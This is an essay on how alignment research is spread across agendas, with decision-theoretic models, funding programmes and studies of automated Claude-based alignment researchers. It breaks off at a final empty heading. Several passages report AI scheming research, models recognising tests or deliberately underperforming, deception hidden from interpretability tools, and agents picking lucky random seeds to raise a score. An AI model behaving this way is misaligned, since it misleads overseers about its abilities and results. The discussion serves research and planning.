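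Some researchers clearly follow their own judgment. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, describes a decade in which research partnerships began with a common project and slowly drifted apart as the partners came to disagree deeply about a matter of taste. Kuhn thought a science keeps its variety through this kind of divergence. Demski also says that he and his usual colleagues later started to converge again.

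Most of this evidence is testimony from people who agreed to talk, so it can show that each influence exists but not how large it is. A training program could measure one of these influences with little effort by asking applicants which agenda they would choose if every mentor were available, then recording what they work on a year after the program ends.

### Surveys of the researchers

In the spring of 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The company pursues alignment approaches it considers neglected, so it had an interest in the answers. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more, though 18% said they were helping to lead an alignment organization. They rated statements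 on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

They generally didn't believe that alignment research was on track to solve the problem or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Yet they were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, which already had many researchers. Next came methods for training and correcting current models, then using AI to solve the problem, and finally theory.

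These answers are compatible. A researcher can think that the field should cover more ground and still consider every neglected agenda less promising than her own. Like the scientists in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, she may also hope that somebody else will explore. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability appeal to people because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. This is plausible, but the respondents did not say it.

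The survey also asked people to predict their colleagues' answers. They predicted well which research directions the community favored but did badly on some other questions. For example, most didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues did. Researchers who misjudge their field's opinion in this way can't defer to it accurately.

Respondents knew which directions their colleagues favored, so we can't tell whether they reported independent impressions. The survey asked what they thought, and the researcher from the opening example could have answered with either her own impression, 60%, or the 20% she reached after taking others' views into account. Answers of the second kind would count the prevailing view more than once.

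In 2026 CaML, a small research group, began polling people on disputed questions in alignment. It says that people it has talked to have very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands. One poll went first to a panel of 15 that included the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, and then to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML planned to publish a comparison of the two groups' answers separately. Participants rated such statements as these:

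- Benchmarks will become useless because models can tell when someone is testing them.
- Deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from interpretability tools.
- Research on how language models learn is underrated relative to work on instilling specific behaviors.

The last statement is directly about the division of labor, and the first two concern assumptions that large parts of the field depend on. One reader commented that agent foundations is neglected relative to everything else and that "barely anyone is trying", but granted that the work might be too hard to become useful. Another objected that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on what the terms meant. The poll's wording is loose and its panel is small, so it is better for identifying what people disagree about than for measuring how many are on each side.

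### A close-knit field

Transformer argues that alignment researchers have built a separate community with its own funders, training programs and places to publish, and that their ideas don't get enough outside scrutiny as a result. Many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where colleagues are often also friends or partners. Coefficient Giving funds much of this community. It is also Transformer's main funder and funded Arb Research's review.

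According to the article, research therefore concentrates in a few small clusters instead of spreading across many agendas. The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes it to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and to grantmakers associated with them. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and reinvent their methods.

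The article also cites a paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues on "scheming", the possibility that AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with work in the 1970s that overstated apes' ability to learn language. They observe that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers that report scheming, and that these authors already believed very powerful AI might be near. Papers by people who share so many assumptions are weaker evidence than the same number by people who don't. This is a reason to trust the findings less, but it doesn't show that too many people study scheming.

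The researchers' main defense in the article is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Academic review in computer science has also deteriorated so much that some overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots. These delays are a good reason to publish quickly, but researchers could post their papers online immediately and still ask outsiders to criticize them.

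Differences in expertise can keep people in a close-knit field working on different things, as they did in photosynthesis research. Alignment researchers may be less separated by expertise. Someone who can run experiments on language models can easily move from red-teaming to sparse coding, so a research fashion can spread faster.

Sparse coding shows that a popular agenda can also lose support. In one of the year's listed outputs, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the method did poorly on practical tasks and that the team had made it a lower priority. Other groups kept working on it, and sparse coding still has more listed outputs than any agenda except red-teaming. This could be healthy disagreement about mixed results, or the other groups may have been slow to follow. It would take another year or two of counts to tell.

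### Agendas that fail together

Spreading researchers over many agendas protects the field only if the agendas don't all fail for the same reason, and even an accurate count of people and papers wouldn't show whether that is true.

Suppose two agendas each have a 30% chance of success, and the field needs only one of them to succeed. If they are independent, there is a 9% chance that both succeed, so the chance that at least one does is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09, or 0.51. Now suppose that their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that one outcome tells you nothing about the other and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. If p is each agenda's chance of success, the chance that both succeed becomes

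p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5 this is 0.195, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.405.

| How the two agendas are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| At most one can succeed | 0.60 |
| Independent | 0.51 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Always succeed or fail together | 0.30 |

If two agendas each have a 30% chance of success, the second adds 21 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds if they are independent, but only 10.5 if their correlation is 0.5. An independent agenda with a 15% chance of success would also add 10.5 points, so a field that already has one agenda at 30% gains as much from an independent second agenda as from a correlated one that is twice as promising. A second method helps most in Kitcher's example of the chemists, because he assumed that at most one of their methods could work.

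Adding more agendas doesn't help much if they share an assumption. Suppose ten agendas all depend on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda independently has a 60% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda alone has a 30% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is just under 50%. If the agendas were fully independent, with the same 30% chance each, two would have a 51% chance of at least one success and ten would have a 97% chance.

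Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to defense in depth, the practice of using several layers of safety measures to protect an AI system in case some fail. They compare seven representative alignment techniques against seven failure modes, the conditions under which a technique may not provide safety, to see how far the techniques' failure modes overlap. If all the techniques had the same failure modes, using them together would be no safer than using one. Partial overlap also reduces the benefit of combining them. Two protections that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if they are independent, but 5.5% of the time if their failures have a correlation of 0.5.

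Arb Research's review of alignment agendas suggests that some of them might fail for the same reasons. Many evaluations stop being informative if a model can recognize a test and behave differently during it. The review lists this criticism, or the related one that models may deliberately underperform, against capability evaluations, red-teaming and tests of whether models can copy themselves. Much interpretability research assumes that future AI will use the same kind of computation as today's networks. Researchers on an agenda called high-actuation spaces think it may not, in which case present tools for reading and steering a network's internal states wouldn't transfer. Nobody has estimated how correlated these possible failures are.

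Other agendas seem to complement each other. Iterative alignment relies on several optimistic assumptions, including that models won't be able to deceive people without practice. Control researchers assume the model is already trying to subvert its safety measures. Control is meant to keep working if the optimistic assumptions fail, at least until models become too capable for its safeguards. A person who moves from iterative alignment to control may therefore protect the field more than one who moves from one kind of evaluation to another, even though both moves would look the same in a count.

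### Concentrated, scattered or impossible to tell

Alignment research has dozens of agendas, and someone is working on nearly all of them, so the field isn't concentrated on a single theory, as Kuhn worried could happen. But most of the effort goes into testing, training and interpreting models that already exist. If what researchers learn from these models doesn't hold for much more capable ones, many agendas could fail at once. In 2024, respondents to the AE Studio survey also doubted that the field covered enough approaches, even though they had reason to think well of their own work. The survey reached mainly readers of one forum.

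The field could also be too scattered. Many of the theory agendas have between one and ten people. These are good places for the next person to go if a few people can make progress on them. If they need more people than that, the field should either staff some of them properly or close them. The review only gives headcounts, which don't show how many people an agenda needs.

We therefore can't work out the best split for alignment the way we can for Kitcher's chemists. But the evidence does support the weaker conclusion that the field is less diversified than a list of 69 agendas makes it look. A researcher who wants to add to its diversity should ask how many people work on B and whether B could still succeed if the assumptions behind A were false. She can partly answer the second question by reading, which she can't do for B's chance of success, and colleagues who think poorly of B may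 be able to help.

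## Arguments and programmes for backing one's own alignment agenda

Suppose the alignment researcher finds that few people work on agenda B and that B could succeed even if the assumptions behind A are false. She still has to decide whether to back B against her colleagues' judgment. Several people in and around the field have written about this decision, often from their own experience. They all distinguish what a person believes from what she works on, but they make the distinction in different ways.

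### Researching one view and betting on another

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of any other equally good judge. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, after each has heard all of the other's reasons. A bystander who knows only their estimates and that they are equally good judges would say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because Adam learns nothing about the tree from the fact that one of the two opinions is his. If he moved the average back toward 80% because the shape of the leaves convinced him, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they already informed his original estimate.

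Few philosophers accept a rule this strong, so by his own standard Lewis should probably give it up. He exempts the rule from itself and admits that this is inelegant. But his advice about work requires only the weaker claim that colleagues' views should count for something.

Lewis worries that if everyone only averaged other people's opinions, nobody would produce new evidence or ideas. He therefore thinks a person can build her own model and argue that the experts are wrong, while accepting that she is probably the one mistaken. She is likely to reach a dead end, but if many people work this way, there is a good chance that one of them will find something better. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who reaches his own conclusions about the economy independently of the consensus and calls this his "worker ant" role. Sumner adds that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus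 policy rather than his own.

An alignment researcher could divide her decisions in the same way. She might spend years on B, but if a company asked her how to protect a system it was about to release, she could recommend the safeguards that most of her colleagues trust. Being wrong about B would mainly waste her own time, while a mistake about the safeguards would harm other people.

Lewis also advises people to report their own impressions, because a group can lose a lot of information if its members defer to one another before reporting. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity in turn, and each announces a figure that gives 80% of the weight to the average so far and 20% to her own observation. The average of all 100 figures is only about as accurate as the average of five independent observations.

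He is skeptical of people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong. He thinks the best of them are like venture capitalists, whose bold guesses come true more often than chance but still usually fail. Such a track record can be a good reason to fund them, even though it is a poor reason to believe them. He also concedes that people may need to be overconfident to do groundbreaking work. If so, he thinks their community should limit the damage from overconfidence rather than celebrate it.

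### Deferring about the agenda

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, remembers people telling him when he entered the field that he had to form his own view of AI safety. He thought this meant working out which agenda was best before he graduated, and the stress almost made him give up. He now thinks accuracy is a weak reason to form one's own view, because he can find people who have thought about a question for longer and average their opinions. He gives more weight to motivation and to the many small research decisions that require a detailed model.

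Nanda imagines ten good researchers who believe ten different things, and he gives each a 10% chance of being right. He thinks he would get far more done by choosing one at random and fully adopting that person's views than by trying to act on the mixture. This depends on how progress grows with effort. If a tenth of his time on an agenda brought a tenth of the progress, dividing his time equally would have the same expected value as specializing. Under Kitcher's S-shaped return function, a tenth of the effort yields only 2.8% of the possible progress, so specializing has about 3.6 times the expected value.

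However, a person who chooses at random isn't following an impression. Nanda says he tries hard to form his own views but makes big decisions largely by deferring. He would therefore give his colleagues' opinions a lot of weight when choosing an agenda, which is nearly the opposite of choosing by his own impression. He would then work on the agenda from a detailed model, which at first might be his mentor's.

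One reply to Nanda gives an example that favors working from one's own model. Bob trusts Alice, who thinks the most valuable work is on making neural networks robust. Because Bob doesn't know her reasons, he has perhaps a 1% chance of making useful progress on robustness, compared with 50% on a topic he understands. Alice is more likely than Bob to be right about which topic matters more, but with these illustrative figures, hers would have to be fifty times as valuable for him to do better by following her. According to the reply, Bob would probably do better still if Alice mentored him. The example shows why he needs a detailed model, though it doesn't have to be his own.

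In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) distinguishes deferring to someone who knows better from deferring to someone who is in charge. An employee can carry out her manager's plan while thinking it mistaken. Cotton-Barratt would like more people to take jobs on agendas that don't fully convince them. He fears that otherwise organizations will pressure their staff to share the leaders' beliefs, or nobody will be able to attempt anything that takes more than about six people. The danger is that the employee gradually mistakes the plan's assumptions for her own beliefs.

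A field can pursue an agenda that few of its members believe in. This can happen if its members act like Lewis's researcher, who works on what seems right to her but bets on the consensus, or like Cotton-Barratt's employee, who works on what seems right to her manager while keeping her own opinion.

Cotton-Barratt generally recommends deferring at first when learning a subject, but he doesn't extend this advice to fields without an agreed measure of progress, and alignment is arguably one. *Tools for deferring gracefully* also lists correlated failures as a danger, since people who all defer to the same few judges will all be wrong when those judges are.

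### Refine

Adam Shimi tried to turn the case for independent thinking into a training program. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that no existing approach seemed likely to solve the whole problem, but that many were "productive mistakes" that others could build on. On this view, a researcher can do useful work on an approach she expects to fail. Shimi focused mainly on conceptual research, which concerns what the problem is and what a solution would look like. He thought newcomers learned from established researchers and absorbed their assumptions, which made it hard for them to see the problem in a new way.

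His program, Refine, was an incubator for people who might develop radically different agendas of their own. Conjecture, the alignment company where he led a team, hosted it from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. The program paid participants a stipend and covered their travel and housing.

Shimi looked for resourceful people whose thinking was unusual for the field. He chose five, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two had already been closely involved with alignment research, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

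Participants spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to reason about alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant repeatedly developed an idea, discussed its assumptions and limits with Shimi, and either wrote it up and dropped it or took it further. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor and tried not to steer them toward an agenda of his own. Several established researchers agreed to assess some of the work at the end.

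The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. *Refine*, the forum's index of posts about the program, lists one on tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones and another on treating AI safety like safety in other branches of engineering.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the program zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment. All five said they would highly recommend the program. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, but he also received negative feedback.

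Shimi blamed the way he had designed the program. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, communities where many people are interested in alignment, so he had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants had most of the traits he thought independent researchers needed, such as generating their own ideas and tolerating insecure work, but each fell short on at least one. He also wished he had given them more exercises, had them look for flaws in models of alignment from the start, and taken them quickly through the state of the art.

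These remedies may conflict. Recruiting from other disciplines would probably bring in new assumptions, but a tour of existing work could teach recruits the field's current assumptions, which was Shimi's complaint about other programs. Participants who learn about a problem from the same material may reach similar conclusions even if nobody tells them what to think. The two participants with their own research ideas were working independently, but by Shimi's standard they added little variety to the field.

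The fact that none of the five participants developed a radically new agenda is weak evidence about how well such a program can work. If each had a 20% chance of developing one, all five would fail about a third of the time. Even with a 45% chance each, all five would fail one time in twenty. Shimi also gave his verdict only weeks after the program ended, and there was no comparison group. At least one participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, went on to help other people's research, later receiving a grant to run conferences on agent foundations.

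Conjecture did not plan a second cohort. Shimi thought that other programs, especially MATS, were already training conceptual researchers well, while his own team was working on a neglected question about how to approach alignment at all. He also came to doubt the aim of training people to find new agendas, because it leaves them to work out what would solve the problem.

### Other ways to pay for variety

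Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave the grant for those conferences. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (Ngo, 2025) lists about $460,000 in donations, $360,000 of it his own money and the rest from a fund that let him choose the recipients. He began by giving on behalf of the AI safety community but came to prefer projects he was unusually excited about. He reasoned that he controls only a tiny part of the community's money and has spent years developing unusual views, so he can add the most by betting on his own taste in research.

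Ngo distinguishes betting on an agenda from believing it will succeed. He gave $100,000 to a researcher called Sahil, though he was unsure how likely Sahil's plans were to achieve their aims and disagreed with parts of his vision. He gave another $100,000 to Apart Research, which runs events where people try out AI safety research. He had thought the community as a whole should fund it, and now says he would give perhaps half as much. He has since decided to hire research assistants for his own work, and would like others who have become wealthy at AI companies to do the same.

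The argument works best for a small donor. Ngo's $360,000 is less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving has given to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, so copying the larger funder would barely change what the field works on. But if Coefficient Giving followed one person's taste, much of the field would have to follow it too. Ngo also says the recipients who best reflect his taste are people he has especially productive discussions with, so he may miss good researchers he has never met.

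A commenter on *Alignment Fellowship*, a proposal for funding researchers, claims that small grants made with good taste do far more good than large funders' grants. The commenter had sought out a mathematician with a doctorate and paid about $12,000 for roughly a year of study. The mathematician later discovered glitch tokens, pieces of text that make a language model behave strangely. This is one success, and the commenter doesn't say how many similar grants produced nothing useful. If one in fifty such grants did as well, each success would cost about $600,000, which might still be a good price.

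AE Studio, which ran the 2024 survey, employs people to work on approaches it considers neglected, so they don't have to find their own funding. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals was on a much larger scale. A funder that names its areas in advance can spread researchers over more agendas, but it will mostly attract the kinds of work it has already thought of.

| Program | Who decides what to try | What could keep a good agenda out |
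|---|---|---|
| Refine | Each participant | People with different assumptions never hear of the program |
| AE Studio | The company | The company overlooks the agenda |
| Open Philanthropy's call | The funder names areas and applicants propose projects | The agenda falls outside the areas |
| Ngo's donations | Ngo | Ngo doesn't know the people working on it |

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of the last three led to agendas that wouldn't otherwise have existed. A funder could start by comparing the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, to see how many in each group were, two years later, working on something that hardly anyone else was.

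### Too little time

A shortage of time is an objection to any division of effort, however researchers choose their work. With ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, Kitcher's model implies that everyone should work on the better method once kN drops below 0.69. In the example of twenty chemists, kN was 4. If that value corresponds to ten years of work, and k shrinks in proportion to the time available, the field should divide its effort when it has ten years but concentrate on the better method when it has less than about 21 months.

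At that threshold, all twenty chemists working on the better method would have a 30% chance of success, half of its ceiling. Concentrating is therefore best only if the entire field, working on the better method until the deadline, would reach no more than half of that ceiling. If the second method's ceiling were 0.06, the threshold would rise to 90% of the better method's ceiling, so concentrating would be best more often.

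Alignment researchers don't know their deadline. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.2, which favors dividing, or 0.03, which favors concentrating. The best split is then 13 and 7, compared with 12 and 8 if k is known to be 0.2.

| Split | Chance of success with a late deadline (k = 0.2) | Chance of success with an early deadline (k = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 58.9% | 27.1% |
| 13 and 7 | 78.1% | 25.1% |

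Dividing researchers loses 2 percentage points if the deadline is early, while concentrating them loses 19 if it is late. The field should put at least one person on the second method unless it is about 98% sure that the deadline is early.

The objection is stronger against entirely new agendas. Kitcher's methods are ready to use, but an agenda that needs three years of preparation gains nothing from a person who joins two years before the deadline. Shimi makes a similar point about Conjecture's Refine programme, writing that training people to create new agendas makes more sense if there is a long time left. A researcher who expects little time could still choose a neglected agenda whose preparation is already done.

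### Agendas that could do harm

Some research could make things worse, such as a method for automating alignment research that also speeds up work on making AI systems more capable. Suppose an agenda would do more harm than good, and each of ten researchers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If each acts on her own judgment, the chance that at least one pursues it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they act only when a majority agrees, the chance is about one in 7,000. When any one person can act alone, the most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

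This is an objection to acting on one's own impression, but the field benefits from the same effect when an agenda is good. If each of ten researchers has only a 10% chance of recognizing its promise, there is a 65% chance that at least one will try it, whereas a majority would almost never approve it. Trying it does little harm if the worst likely outcome is that one researcher wastes a few years.

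A researcher considering agenda B should distinguish her colleagues' doubts about whether it will work from their fears that it could do harm. She can reasonably work on B even if most of them expect it to fail. But if even a few careful colleagues think it dangerous, she should hold off until she has answered them. If she chooses B because it is neglected, she should also ask whether it is dangerous, since others may have considered it and left it alone for that reason.

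For some projects, publishing the results is more dangerous than doing the research. A researcher could start such a project on her own judgment and let others help decide what to release.

### Successes nobody can recognize

By the rough rule from the bandit models, researchers need about 50 projects under each agenda to tell a 60% success rate from a 40% one, assuming they know which projects succeeded. If they judge each project correctly only 60% of the time, they will see success rates of 52% and 48%, and will need about 1,250 projects under each agenda. An alignment field with feedback this weak might stay divided indefinitely.

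The field might gain nothing from a second agenda if it can't reliably tell which agenda's technique works. Suppose agendas A and B have each produced a technique, and the field can use only one. There is a 60% chance that only A's technique works, a 30% chance that only B's does, and a 10% chance that neither does. With a perfect test, the field would succeed 90% of the time. If the test picks the working technique 75% of the time when there is one, the field succeeds 67.5% of the time by following it. If the test does so less than two-thirds of the time, the field does best to use A's technique whatever the result, and succeeds 60% of the time, as it would have without B.

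This objection also applies to any spread of effort. If the techniques can be used together, the field doesn't have to choose between them. Some researchers can also work on improving the test, which makes every neglected agenda more worthwhile. In the example, raising the test's accuracy from two-thirds to three-quarters adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success.

Weak feedback also makes it harder to know whom to trust. Nanda suggests asking whether experts would find out if they were wrong, so he is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians. By that test, alignment researchers deserve less deference than chemists. But the researcher who favors B gets no better feedback than her colleagues, so Lewis could reply that she should trust herself less too. If she works on B because she is convinced of it, she may also go years without seeing a result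 that would change her mind.

### Too few people

If every researcher follows her own impression, each agenda may end up with too few people. Suppose an agenda's chance of success follows Kitcher's S-shaped curve and reaches its maximum of 30% with twenty people. With ten people the chance would be 15%, and with one person only 0.2%. If twenty researchers each start their own agenda, and the agendas succeed or fail independently, there is about a 4% chance that any of them succeeds, compared with 30% if all twenty work on one agenda.

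This is an argument against everyone founding an agenda, but not against having several agendas with enough people on each. The people working on an agenda don't all have to believe in it. Cotton-Barratt's employees could work on one that only its leader finds convincing, and the assistants Ngo plans to hire could do the same on Ngo's agenda. Nanda would like every researcher with an idea for an agenda to have funding and enough help, even when he thinks the agenda is worthless. He suggests that people without their own view can provide that help by joining whichever agenda suits them best.

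Most researchers don't have Ngo's money, so the researcher who favors B would have to persuade a funder or a few colleagues. Trying to persuade them would also test her impression. Lewis recommends that anyone who thinks they have a powerful new argument publish it and see whether the experts move toward their view. If she makes her case for B and nobody has joined her after a year, the agenda probably still has too few people to succeed, and she has some reason to lower her 60%.

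## AI research agents that share one underlying model

A researcher who can't persuade anyone to join her on agenda B may be able to staff it with AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task over many steps. In two studies from 2026, teams of agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed and tested methods for aligning other models. The agents in each team were copies of one model, so it is unclear whether twenty of them would add as much variety to a field as twenty researchers, or hardly more than one.

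### Separate sessions, shared errors

Two copies of a model working in separate sessions don't have access to each other's conclusions, and they may reach different ones because language models usually generate text partly at random. Each copy's answer is an independent impression in the sense that it doesn't take the other copies' conclusions into account, but the copies may still make the same mistakes.

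Suppose a model picks the better of two agendas 70% of the time. If each copy independently has a 70% chance of being right about any given pair, a majority of 21 copies will be right 97.4% of the time, like the 21 researchers who shared their impressions in the cascade example. But if every copy gets the same 70% of pairs right, all 21 will agree every time, and the majority will be right only 70% of the time. A user can find out which case is closer by asking many copies the same question. If they always agree, asking more than one copy doesn't improve the answer.

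A copy's answer also partly reflects human opinion, because the model learned from text that includes papers in which researchers defend their agendas. Anyone who averages its answer with those researchers' estimates therefore counts some of their views twice.

### Nine agents with different starting points

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. This task stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

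That score probably overstates the agents' ability, because they could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the better methods to Anthropic's production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents shared their findings on a forum. To keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas, the researchers gave each a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability tools for one agent and reweighting the training data for another, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned directions, and had Claude sort both teams' ideas into eleven families of methods. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training,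 in which a model learns from its own outputs. The directed agents kept using more varied methods, improved faster and finished with a higher score. There was only one team of each kind, though, so luck may explain part of the difference.

In earlier development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The pool was also heavily skewed toward favorites such as self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

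### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks), and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared literature survey and a leaderboard of results, proposed a method, and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For all ten behaviors, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

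Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the alignment failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect performance, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

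Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upward. Chen and colleagues add that the 28 researchers may not have included the strongest in alignment. In the experiment, many tested attempts beat a few untested ones, which would probably also happen if both groups were people.

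### How varied the agents' ideas were

Across all their runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, but most of those for any one failure were variations of a single method. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two answers over the other. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each failure. On two failures, the agents did switch to preference optimization after it began to score better, but they switched more or less together, much as Kuhn expected of scientists who all apply one rule to the same evidence.

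Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas could keep a team's methods varied. They ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each. Some teams started with no human idea, some with one shared idea, and some with a different idea for each of the five agents. They measured variety by the entropy of the methods over eight families, where b bits is equivalent to 2ᵇ equally common families. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits (about 3.7 families), compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams that shared an idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits (1.3 families). The five ideas didn't improve the results either. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though not by a clear margin.

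This result seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which assigned directions succeeded, but the two tests differed. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a vague direction, within which it came up with its own ideas. Chen and colleagues gave each agent one researcher's detailed plan and allowed it to switch to something better after a fair try. The two studies also used different problems and different versions of Claude. The later result is less likely to be luck, because it comes from seven teams of each kind. Together, the studies suggest that different starting points can produce variety but may not maintain it.

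Agents may be right to converge on one method. They receive a score after every attempt and can drop a method that does badly, so they lose less by agreeing early than researchers who wait years for a result. Across the ten failures, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that exploration was the productive part. But variety declined only slightly over the runs, and early attempts at any problem tend to bring the easiest gains.

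Zollman's bandit model suggests that hiding agents' results from one another can also keep them varied. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a run on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% with the forum. This is the opposite of the Zollman effect, but each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under the same conditions differed by more than these two figures do.

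### Making the variety last

A coordinator can also check each proposal before an agent acts on it. In one run on sycophancy and one on power seeking, Chen and colleagues allowed a method only if a Claude model rated it surprising enough. The winning methods were more novel than those from the ordinary runs, and they scored better on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking. In a separate audit of the trained models in simulated conversations, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse.

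Holding agents to an assigned method can make them perform much worse. Another team working on sycophancy could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and a checker rejected everything else. The team closed at most 4.5% of the gap, while an unrestricted team closed 26.4%. A coordinator who spreads agents over several methods has to accept that some will perform this poorly. As with Kitcher's chemists, the spread can be worthwhile if a weaker method might succeed where the better one fails, but a benchmark score for each method doesn't measure how often that happens.

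### Sameness in everyday answers

Evidence that models repeat themselves also comes from tasks unrelated to research. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to score how similar pairs of responses were. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs of responses fell between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

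Two answers to the same question will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. An average of 0.71 to 0.82 between two models therefore doesn't establish that they had the same ideas. However, pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

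Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, but people have long made the same comparison. In a small pilot, they tried to collect human answers to three requests, but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tested whether rewording a request makes the answers more varied. When they asked a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labeling model could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that increase could be due to chance. A coordinator who tells each copy of a model to be original may therefore get more varied wording without many more ideas.

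### AI tools and the topics scientists study

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, compared the range of topics covered by natural science papers that did and did not use AI. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million published between 1980 and 2025. They then placed papers on a map of topics and measured how much of the map a sample covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less than the others, and the pattern appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less in work that followed up on AI papers.

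Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists toward topics with plenty of data. If so, each scientist may benefit from moving to such a topic while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. However, AI papers could cluster on those topics because the methods work there, even if no scientist has abandoned a neglected topic. The study also leaves out computer science, the field closest to alignment, and most of its evidence predates language models. It offers little guidance on what happens when the researchers are copies of one model.

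### Who sets the split

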